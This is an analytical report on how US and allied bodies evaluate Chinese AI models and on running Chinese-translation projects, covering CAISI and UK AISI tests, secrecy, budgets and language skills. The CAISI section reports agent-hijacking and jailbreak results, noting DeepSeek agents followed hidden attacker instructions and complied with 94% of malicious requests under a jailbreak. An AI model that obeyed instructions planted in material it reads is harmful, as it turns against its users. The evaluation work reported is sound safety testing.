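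Political staff write committee reports under a chairman who has usually already taken a public position. The House set up its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023 to investigate and recommend policy. In November 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, and the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino, both Republicans, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They wrote in the foreword that they had opened the investigation because they believed AI was following the pattern of Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, so they had a conclusion in mind before they had the documents (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026).

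The report is still worth reading, because a committee can get evidence that a think tank can't. Over seven months, the staff obtained company records, written answers and internal model evaluations in an inquiry centred on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Awkwardly for Washington, the staff found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) competes at that price.

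The evidence about Beijing's motives is weaker. The chairmen quote researchers at a state academy on "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. These are the researchers' words, not the State Council's, and they are quoted in translation. Anyone who wants to repeat the phrase should check the Chinese text to see whether the researchers were describing, proposing or criticising a policy. The foreword also relies on an unnamed American AI developer for its claim that the newest model from Zhipu, a Beijing company, can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that had been held back as too dangerous five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, though it may well be right.

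Laboratory tests support the narrowest claims. Government engineers run a model on a fixed set of tasks and count the successes. The result can show what the model does under those conditions, but not what China's leaders intend to do with it.

### Who asks, who answers and what the public sees

| Body | Who asks | Who answers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | The president, officials, Congress | Career analysts | A short yearly threat assessment |
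| State Department | The secretary of state, diplomats | Its intelligence bureau, embassies | Very little of the analysis |
| Defense Department | Congress, by law, every year | Defence officials and analysts | A long report on China's armed forces, without the classified material |
| US-China Commission | Congress | 12 commissioners and their staff | Yearly report, hearings, testimony |
| House Select Committee | Its chairman | Political staff | Reports and letters, sometimes with a secret annex |
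| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The White House, the commerce secretary | Engineers | Some test results |
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | Engineers | Some test results |
| EU Intelligence and Situation Centre | EU foreign-policy officials, member states | Analysts who rely on national agencies | Almost nothing |
| Australia's Office of National Intelligence | The prime minister and ministers | Career analysts | Almost nothing |

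Outside the United States, governments often announce a decision without publishing the analysis behind it. In February 2025 Australia's Home Affairs Department banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, citing an "unacceptable" security risk. It said it had considered a threat analysis but did not publish one. Italy's privacy regulator had blocked DeepSeek's app a few days earlier because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. That legal finding is not evidence of how capable or secure the model was.

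Britain publishes somewhat more. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, issued a long report on China in 2023, with asterisks marking where the government had removed text. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes test results on Chinese models, which are useful for checking the American results.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

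The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and took another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish its evaluations.

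Its first test came out that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a job for its user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow the attacker's instructions. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

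Later tests give a rough history of the gap.

| Model and developer | Published | CAISI's main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Modest gain on DeepSeek's V3.1, still behind the leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | July 2026 | Level with a US model about 6 months older, or about 4 months older in hacking |
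| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Tested on hacking only: better than GLM-5.2, far below the best US models |

The V4 evaluation by CAISI (2026) explains how CAISI converts nine test scores into a lag in months. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing, and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then expresses ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

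V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI then looked for an older American model that performed about as well as V4 and found GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

This work takes programmers, security specialists and a lot of computing power. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI ran a downloaded copy on rented servers with some of Nvidia's best chips. The work requires very little Chinese, because mathematics problems and debugging tasks can be set in English. Testing for censorship is the main exception. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English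 would have made the model look almost uncensored. CAISI also had to decide what counted as a talking point and whether a Chinese answer agreed with it, and readers need Chinese to challenge those decisions.

### Objections to the tests

The 2025 evaluation came with a political message from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later results count against the reasonable suspicion that it designed the tests to please him. In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on that model. The engineers also used the prompt Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's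 scores by 5 to 10%.

The 2025 claim about cost is harder to defend. NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American models, but its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI again used a single American model for comparison, but it explained how it had excluded the others, and the result favoured DeepSeek. These findings go out of date with every new model or price list, so a buyer should redo the calculation for their own task.

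By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was roughly level with American models that were two months old, so the company's estimate of V4's lag was about six months shorter than CAISI's. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 finished within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three: a set of hacking puzzles, an abstract-reasoning test and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI built two of these three tests, two include tasks the public can't see, and CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the puzzles. It also gave five subject areas equal weight, so the single hacking test counted for as much as three mathematics tests together.

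CAISI has good answers to a charge of cherry-picking. It committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. It keeps some tasks secret because a model that has seen the answers in training will score too well. To rule out a faulty set-up, it repeated a public science test and got the same score DeepSeek had reported. But none of this shows that weighting five subjects equally suits a particular user. A company that wants to summarise customer emails cheaply has little reason to care about the hacking puzzles.

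CAISI tested the safeguards of American and Chinese models under different conditions. It ran the American models with their developers' filters, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with only the refusals trained into them. It warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might produce different results. The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but much less fair for a business choosing between two online services.

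The best outside check is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the same American model CAISI had matched it with. Across both kinds of test, UK AISI put the two newest open-weight Chinese models it examined 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. It described the gap as narrowing but warned that the figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the big jumps American models had made in April 2026.

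The two institutes are not fully independent. CAISI runs some of its tests with UK AISI's software, and they tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 got to step 17 of 32 in the simulated attack on average, while the best American models got past step 28. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. However, the network had no defenders, and K3's overall hacking score was based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the result is useful mainly as an early warning.

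Some outsiders think that officials still underrate Chinese models. In April 2026, the White House said that models trained on the outputs of American ones without permission did not match the originals' full performance. A security tester replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) that GLM-5.1, allegedly trained on Opus 4.6, had beaten it on a private test of finding and exploiting real flaws. This result contradicts the White House more than it does CAISI, which rated the next version of GLM level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. The result also comes from a single private test that nobody else can repeat.

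### Cuts and reorganisations

The public figures for staff cuts mostly cover whole agencies and seldom show how many of those who left had worked on China. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that the CIA would lose about 1,200 posts over several years. The State Department laid off 1,353 people in the United States in July. In August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, announced that it would shrink by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. In March the defence secretary had ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which had commissioned long-range studies of China for decades, and asked for a plan to rebuild it in a different form.

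Outsiders also can't tell from the budget whether China analysis lost money or gained it at the expense of other subjects. The administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence in fiscal year 2026, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but the breakdown is in a classified annex.

The bill described in that report would have repealed the laws behind the intelligence agencies' foreign-languages programme and required a plan to cut ODNI's staff. It would also have stopped one intelligence account from supporting joint analysis with non-profit organisations that take money from foreign governments outside the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). These provisions are better evidence of what the committee wanted than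 of what happened to the staff, because repealing a programme's legal basis doesn't dismiss its linguists.

The effects are easier to see at CAISI because it is small. Critics had warned in Fortune (2025) that planned layoffs could cripple its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. The testing work continued under the new name, but the leadership kept changing. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI to report informally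 to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

### What secrecy adds and what it costs

Government analysts can use intercepted messages, satellite images, informants and confidential company records to learn things they can't learn from public documents, such as whether a shipment of banned chips arrived or what an official said in a closed meeting. Only people with security clearances can see most of this material, which limits whom the agencies can hire.

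The drawback is that fewer people can find mistakes in these assessments. In the best-documented example, US intelligence agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A Senate inquiry found two years later that the underlying intelligence did not support most of their main judgements. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version of the assessment.

Published tests are much easier to check because any reader can notice discrepancies and ask about them. For example, CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. The Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, gave the same model 24%. The settings may have differed, and the gap doesn't change any conclusions.

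Government testing became more secretive in 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. About a week later Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) agreed that the National Security Agency's expertise was essential, but argued that businesses needed CAISI's public findings to avoid unsafe Chinese models and that outside researchers built on those findings. The government completed its framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had still not published it in September,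 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

It is unclear how far the order applied to Chinese models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July, after the reported order, and NIST later listed an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August. Yet the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The order may have been mainly about American models, or officials may not have fully enforced it until after the summer. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions.

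An official who receives a secret briefing on Chinese AI can ask which of its conclusions depend on the secret sources. If none do, an outside specialist can check the reasoning against public documents. If the main conclusion does, the official should ask whether a second team has examined the sources. The November 2026 House report has a classified annex, so a minister's adviser in London or Canberra who cites the report but can't read the annex can rely only on what the public pages support.

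## Run or judge a translation project

People who can't see secret evidence about Chinese AI have to rely on what China publishes, and most of them need it translated. A translation project finds Chinese documents, translates some into English and publishes the translations for anyone to quote.

If a Chinese ministry issues a new AI policy of 10,000 characters, the English translation will run to about 6,500 words. Translating takes less than half of the total time. Someone also has to find the policy, decide that it is worth translating, check the terms, explain the obscure parts, publish the translation and correct it later.

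### The work, step by step

Finding the policy mostly means reading the same websites every day. CSET publishes some of this reading through Scout, a free tool launched in September 2023. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, editors screen new articles from 12 Chinese outlets, including the science ministry's newspaper and several technology news sites, and add material that CSET's analysts are reading. They drop advertisements, summaries of foreign news and anything too vague to inform English readers much. A machine-learning model drafts a summary of each remaining article, one editor checks it against the Chinese, and another reviews the result. The Observatory still advises against citing the summaries, which are meant for skimming and may contain errors from machine translation or summarisation. It also advises against using Scout for statistics, because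 the tool isn't comprehensive and offers no bulk dataset.

Failures at this stage are hard to see, since readers don't miss a document they have never heard of. In 2018 China's *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies that the country depended on importing. CSET published the articles in English for the first time in May 2022, according to the list of work in *Ben Murphy*, CSET's page on its translation manager. You can test a project's coverage by asking a specialist which five documents matter most on a subject and counting how many the project has.

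Choosing which documents to translate takes judgement. Interpret: China, a project of the think tank CSIS, publishes its selection criteria. It considers who wrote and published a document, how widely others cite it, and whether it shows the range of a debate. It also considers whether the text states the official line or makes a new argument that might affect policy, and whether its authors meant it as a signal.

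These criteria are sensible, but the choices still influence what readers think China is like. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, an article in the journal *Babel*, compared 335 of the project's Chinese texts with their English versions. It attributed the archive's slant more to the selection and framing of texts than to mistranslation. Security rivalry and economic development were the dominant themes, with occasional surges in material on Taiwan and military tension. The study examined only texts the project had chosen, so it can't show how far the archive departs from what Chinese officials and scholars usually write about. Its findings do suggest that someone judging a project should review the list of translated titles before checking the translations for errors.

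Translating the example takes an experienced person about three days, at a common working pace of 2,000 to 2,500 English words a day. Another translator then needs about a day to compare the two texts line by line, paying most attention to verbs that express commitment, names and numbers. Chinese has units for ten thousand and a hundred million, so a tired translator can easily add or lose a zero when converting large numbers.

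A subject specialist can check the technical terms in half a day if the translator has marked the doubtful ones. Even common words can be hard to translate. In late 2025 CSET (2025) listed a new translation of a draft standard, "Cybersecurity Technology – Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications", whose title uses both "security" and "safety" for the same Chinese word, *anquan*. The translator has to decide each time which one the drafters meant, and an engineer and a lawyer might well disagree. A count of Chinese "AI safety" standards in English therefore depends partly on translators' decisions.

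Murphy keeps a public record of such decisions in the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, with the date each entry last changed. He marks "Smart Brain", an AI model from the internet company 360, as a tentative translation because the company's website had no English. The classified-advertising site 58.com has a model whose Chinese name is pronounced *Lingxi*, but Murphy found that its English name is ChatLing. A translator who didn't know this would write "Lingxi", and an analyst might then count one model as two. The glossary also lists two Chinese spellings of Alan Turing's name, so a keyword search for one can miss articles that use the other.

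Some documents are useless in English without notes. When CSET translated the science ministry's announcement of the members of an expert group on AI, it added information about each of them. Short notes on the 10,000-character policy might take a day. An introductory essay on where the policy came from and what its slogans have meant in the past might take four more days and needs someone who knows Party history.

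Publishing takes half a day if the project has a standard format and no copyright problem. China's copyright law doesn't protect laws, regulations and other official documents, so the example should be safe to publish. But a project normally needs the owner's permission to publish a full translation of a newspaper essay or an interview with an engineer. The Chinese text should appear beside the English, because hardly anyone can check the translation without it. The project should also save a dated copy in case the original disappears.

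Corrections add an average of half a day per document, though most documents need none and a few need a lot. CSIS invites readers to report errors and admits that many phrases allow more than one translation. A project that has published hundreds of translations and no corrections probably hasn't looked for mistakes. A project also has to track changes to the original, because people may keep quoting a draft long after the final version has replaced it. The standard that CSET translated, for example, was a draft for comment.

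| Step | Days | Who can do it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and choose | 0.5 | Someone who reads Chinese sources daily | A specialist names important texts the project lacks |
| Translate | 3 | Professional translator | "Explore" becomes "will"; a number is ten times too big |
| Check against the Chinese | 1 | Another translator | Readers with both texts find missing sentences |
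| Check terms | 0.5 | Engineer or lawyer who reads some Chinese | One company or term has several English names |
| Annotate | 1, or 5 with an essay | Analyst of the subject | Only China specialists can use the text |
| Publish | 0.5 | Editor | The Chinese is missing or the link is dead |
| Correct | 0.5 | Editor and translator | People cite a draft as the final rule |

A clearly written policy takes an estimated 7 working days in total with short notes, or 11 with an essay. A technical standard could take much longer.

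None of the well-known projects seem to publish their translation costs, and translators' rates vary widely, so any estimate has to assume a daily rate. If a day of skilled work costs $700, or about $154,000 a year including benefits and overheads, a translation of the policy costs $4,900 with short notes and $7,700 with an essay. At $500 a day the figures are $3,500 and $5,500, and at $1,000 a day they are $7,000 and $11,000. A machine-translated first draft could shorten the three days of translating, but the other steps would remain.

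A commissioner quoted for translation alone should therefore expect to pay for at least as much work again. When one quote is much cheaper than another, it usually omits steps, and the second translator is the easiest to leave out.

### Four ways to organise a project

CSET employs its own translators. Murphy, who runs the team, spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst, editor and translation manager. An in-house team can translate a Chinese term the same way for years, and its translators can ask a colleague who specialises in chips what a sentence means. The main disadvantage for outsiders is that the team serves the centre's own research and its American policy readers first.

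DigiChina relies on a network of contributors, which by 2020 had included more than 40 professors, students, think-tank scholars and analysts in government and industry. Many gave time that their employers were paying for. By then the project had produced more than 80 translations and analyses, according to a Stanford Cyber Policy Center interview with Graham Webster. A network like this can find a specialist in data law or telecoms without hiring one, but contributors have other jobs and can't be ordered to translate a dull regulation by a deadline. Webster hoped that further fundraising would pay for more in-house editors and researchers.

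The Center for Strategic Translation adds the most explanation. It publishes each document in Chinese and English with an introductory essay, footnotes and entries in a glossary of Party slogans. Palladium, its parent foundation's magazine, announced the center in November 2022 with *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation*, which argued that many of the tools specialists had used to understand Chinese politics no longer worked under Xi Jinping. In The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*, founders Tanner Greer and Matt Ellison argued that without annotation, only the few experts who could already read the documents in Chinese would be able to use the translations.

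This is a good argument, but a writer can influence readers more through an essay than through any choice of verb. If much of the slant comes from framing, as the *Babel* study suggests, the most helpful translations also call for the most caution. Readers can protect themselves by reading the document before the essay.

Interpret: China covers the widest range of material, from speeches and official documents to academic papers. Its 23 advisers include several of the best-known scholars of Chinese politics and security, and Elsa Kania, one of the four translators of the 2017 AI plan. Few of the advisers are technologists, so the project's technical terms need more careful checking than its political ones.

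| Project | Output | People | Funders | Latest clear sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Translations, glossary, summaries on Scout | In-house team | Coefficient Giving from the start | Glossary revised, March 2026 |
| DigiChina | Over 80 translations and analyses by 2020 | Over 40 contributors by 2020 | Ford Foundation; earlier, a Harvard and MIT initiative on AI ethics | Expert forum, 2025 |
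| Center for Strategic Translation | First batch in November 2022, total unclear | Greer as director | American Governance Foundation, its parent | Website, spring 2024 |
| Interpret: China | 200 translations by March 2023, at least 335 by 2025 | CSIS staff and 23 advisers | Carnegie Corporation; earlier also Ford | Project page, March 2026 |

The table shows how hard it is to tell whether a project is doing well. DigiChina still describes itself as a continuing project with major funding from Ford, but the grant Webster described in 2020 was for two years. The Center for Strategic Translation gave both summer 2023 and summer 2024 as the start of its training seminars for journalists, students and government analysts, so the seminars may have begun a year late.

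Interpret: China is better documented. According to an older CSIS page, it began in February 2022 with money from Ford and Carnegie; the current page lists only Carnegie. Moriyasu (2023), in *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears*, counted 200 translations after 13 months, or about 15 a month. If the 335 texts in the *Babel* study were the whole archive, the pace then fell to four or five a month. The drop may reflect the loss of a funder or an early rush to fill an empty website. CSIS still had a project page, *Interpret*, in March 2026.

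Someone starting a small project on AI would do best to combine two of these models, paying one or two translators to keep the terms consistent and using a network of specialists to check them. They can leave essays until they know which documents people use.

### How the public lost the government's translations

For almost 40 years the US government did much of this work for anyone willing to subscribe. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), part of the CIA, translated foreign broadcasts, newspapers and speeches for officials. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014), the public could buy a broad selection from 1974. The service's deputy director, J. Niles Riddel, said in 1992 that intelligence officials valued the private scholars who used the material and contributed to national debate. By sharing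 translations it had already paid for, the government got a good deal of outside analysis free.

In the mid-1990s a database called World News Connection replaced FBIS's daily reports. The service became the Open Source Center in 2005 and remained under the CIA.

Public access to the translations ended on 31 December 2013, not in 2015 as Greer and Ellison state. The Federation reported the closure within weeks, and the Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection*, a history written for librarians, gives the same date. The later date probably comes from a reorganisation on 1 October 2015, when the CIA renamed the centre the Open Source Enterprise and put it in a new Directorate of Digital Innovation. In the Federation's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015), a CIA spokesman said the agency had no plans to resume regular releases.

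The CIA gave practical reasons for the closure. It said the feed to subscribers was out of date and too expensive to modernise, and that people could now find foreign news and machine translation on the internet. Its argument had some merit, because copyright restrictions had already made the public service less useful and BBC Monitoring offered a similar one.

But the centre also produced analysis, which subscribers could not replace with a web search. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missing the Open Source Center / World News Connection* (2014) passed on a report that the centre's Russia analysts had noticed that the closing ceremony of the Sochi Olympics included a song calling for Alaska's return to Russia. The version played was instrumental, so machine translation would not have helped.

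### Why the translation-centre bills stalled

In July 2021 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House introduced a bill to bring the public service back, at least for China. An aide told Reuters that the new centre would systematically translate speeches, strategies, journal articles and procurement contracts, and explain Party slogans to non-experts (*US congressmen reach back into Cold War armory to respond to China*, Reuters, in The Business Standard). Reuters put the cost at $80 million a year. The draft *Open Translation and Analysis Center Authorization Act* (2021) would authorize $85 million for the first year and $80 million for each of the next four, or $405 million in all.

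The bill put the State Department in charge and encouraged it to bring in the CIA as a co-sponsor. It required the centre to check each translation's accuracy before publishing it. On copyright, the bill in effect let the centre publish Chinese government and Party documents as freely as American government ones. If copyright prevented the centre from publishing a text, officials and government contractors would get the translation on a private website and the public would get a summary.

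The bill did not pass. In November 2022 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar centre the first of its recommendations to Congress, which did not adopt it either. On 11 April 2024 two of the original sponsors, Joaquin Castro and Mike Gallagher, tried again by introducing the Open Translation Center Act with Senator Tammy Baldwin, according to the Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro's *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act* (2024).

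The *Open Translation Center Act* (2024) kept the same funding but changed who would control the centre. A board of five outside experts would make its decisions independently of the government. The secretary of state and the director of national intelligence would each appoint two members, and the head of the US Copyright Office would appoint the fifth. The bill also dropped the earlier copyright rules and directed the centre to consider American and international copyright commitments when choosing and publishing texts. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

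No successor appears to have followed by late 2026. The Congressional Record's *CASTRO, JOAQUIN (a Representative from Texas)* lists no such bill between January and May 2026 from Castro, the sponsor most likely to try again. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission seems to have moved on to other priorities. Its *Recommendations* lists the key recommendations it published in November 2025, and none concerns a translation centre. A short provision in a large defence or intelligence bill would be easier to miss than a standalone bill.

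The sponsors don't seem to have explained the failures in public, so the reasons can only be inferred from the bills and their circumstances. Party politics is an unlikely reason, since both bills had sponsors from both parties. Copyright is more plausible. The sponsors rewrote the copyright part and gave the Copyright Office a say in appointing the board, which suggests that someone had objected to the first version. Cost may also have mattered. Reuters noted that monitoring China's much larger modern media would be a huge and expensive job, and that much translated Chinese material was already free online.

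The bill most likely failed because no powerful agency needed the centre. The Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin's *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research into China* argued that the only well-funded organisations translating open sources belonged to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This was a good reason to create a public centre, but it also meant that the agencies with the most influence over intelligence spending already had translations. The people who would gain most were scholars, journalists and congressional staff, who control no budget they could bargain with. Most bills fail without anyone opposing them, and this one lost a leading Republican when Gallagher left Congress the same month. Even if it had passed, Congress would have had to vote separately to fund the centre.

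A cheaper option was to share the CIA's translations. The commission had earlier urged Congress to make them available to all analysts, and the Federation suggested releasing as much unclassified material as possible. The government has already paid for the translations, so the main extra costs would be checking copyright and running a website. Outsiders would still have no say in what the CIA chose to translate.

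### What $80 million would buy

At $700 a day, $80 million would pay to translate about 16,300 policies like the example with short notes, or about 10,400 with essays. The centre couldn't have spent everything on translation, because both bills also required it to write biographies of leaders, explain institutions and weapons systems, and train analysts. Half the money would pay for about 8,200 documents a year with notes, or 5,200 with essays.

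At the same rates, the first 200 translations from Interpret: China would have cost about $980,000, assuming all were as long as the example and had short notes. That is just over 1% of the centre's yearly budget. If Congress was unwilling to spend $80 million, it could have started with $5 million and still paid for about 1,000 documents a year, probably more than the four private projects publish together.

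Staffing could have been harder than funding. Spending half of the $80 million on translation would have required about 260 full-time people, more than five times CSET's resident staff, and the centre would have had to recruit many of them from the same small pool as the CIA.

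## Staff a team that can read technical Chinese

There are few possible recruits because the work requires Chinese, technical knowledge of AI, and knowledge of how Chinese institutions work, and few people learn all three. Someone who is excellent at one of them can still badly misread a document.

### How each skill misleads on its own

Suppose a Chinese city announces a computing centre with 5 exaflops of power, or 5 billion billion operations a second. A translator with perfect Chinese but no technical training might translate the announcement correctly, then greatly overestimate the centre's power by comparing that figure with the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ranking measures calculations on 64-bit numbers, while AI centres usually quote a figure for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but much faster to process. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion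 16-bit operations a second but only 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones. If the centre used A100s, the figure to compare with the ranking would be about 0.3 exaflops.

An engineer who can't read Chinese can be misled by a summary. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications". If a summary shortens this to "70% adoption of AI agents", the engineer will think of software that carries out long tasks by itself and find the target astonishing. But the target in the Chinese text also covers terminals, such as phones and computers, so China could meet it largely by selling phones with AI features.

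Official English versions don't always solve this. The Lowy Institute article *Lost in translation*, on Australia's shortage of Mandarin speakers, cites Sabine Mokry's comparison of 91 Chinese foreign-policy statements with their English translations. In 70% of the substantive differences, the Chinese version signalled more "illegitimate ambitions" than the English one. Mokry didn't study AI policy, and deciding which ambitions are illegitimate takes judgement, but an engineer who reads only the official English will probably miss something.

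A specialist in Party politics knows that Beijing makes AI companies censor their services, but may not know that some of the censorship in DeepSeek's app comes from a filter that isn't included when a company downloads the model. When the app refuses to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989, the specialist may therefore assume that every copy of the model is equally censored. Someone has to test a downloaded copy to find out how much censorship remains, as the US government's testers at CAISI did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

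Even two of the skills may not be enough. In his essay *Lost in translation*, Messingschlager, a German historian of China, distinguishes competence (data and language) from expertise (context and judgement). His main example is "common prosperity", the slogan of a campaign Xi Jinping launched in 2021. Western commentators translated it easily but took it for a return to Maoism, although Chinese officials said it did not mean equal incomes or "robbing the rich". Messingschlager may trust those officials too much, since they had good reason to reassure investors. As an academic who advises German federal institutions, he also has an interest in governments listening to academics. But he is surely right that translating a slogan correctly is little help in predicting what officials will do with it.

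### How many people are learning Chinese

Fewer than 2,000 Americans a year study in China, compared with about 11,000 in 2019, according to *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), a report by a working group of the US-China Education Trust. Others cite a count of 1,104 by the American embassy in Beijing. These figures look inconsistent mainly because they were produced by different methods.

The trust's figures come from Open Doors, a yearly survey of American universities. Its *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) gives 11,639 students for 2018/19 and 1,749 for 2023/24. Martel (2024) explains in *U.S. Student Mobility Trends to China* that the survey counts citizens and permanent residents who get credit from their home university, from the autumn through the following summer. It therefore leaves out Americans who enrol for a whole degree at a Chinese university such as Tsinghua.

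In *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*, Camp recounts that Ambassador Nicholas Burns asked his embassy staff for a count before he left Beijing in January 2025, and they got it by contacting Chinese universities. This method should find degree students but could easily miss people who came for a three-week summer course. If the embassy counted who was there at one time, while Open Doors adds up everyone who came during a year, both numbers can be right. But the two counts can't be mixed to measure the decline. The fall from Open Doors' 11,000 to the embassy's 1,104 is 90%, while the fall on the Open Doors figures alone is 85%.

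Burns has also put the low point at around 350 students in 2022, according to USCET's *Event recap* of the report's launch. Open Doors reports 211 for 2021/22 and 469 for 2022/23, which average 340, so he may have been referring to the calendar year.

| Academic year | Americans in mainland China | In Taiwan | In Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 1,270 | 2,314 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 451 | 543 |
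| 2020/21 | 382 | 100 | 32 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 468 | 120 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 1,685 | 259 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 1,849 | 485 |

Few of these students stay long enough to learn much Chinese. Of all Americans who studied abroad in 2024/25, 62% went for a summer or for eight weeks or less, according to the announcement of the latest Open Doors survey (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*). If the share was the same in China in 2023/24, only about 660 of the 1,749 stayed longer. It's worth checking the China figure in the new survey before quoting the 1,749.

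Enrolment in Chinese at American universities has fallen much less. It peaked in 2013 and was 13% lower by 2016, according to USC's *Studying Chinese in America*. It fell another 14.3% by 2021, according to Modern Language Association figures reproduced by the language site Pinyin.info. The South China Morning Post, using the same association's database, puts the total fall at 26%. The association's 2021 census also listed 105 fewer Chinese programmes, according to Slator's *US Language Course Enrollment Declines*. Relations with Beijing can explain only part of this, because enrolment in all foreign languages fell 16.6% over roughly the same period, according to AAC&U, an association of American colleges. Graduate enrolment in Chinese, the figure most relevant to hiring analysts, fell by 30% between 2016 and 2021, from 1,266 to 892. No later census seems to be available.

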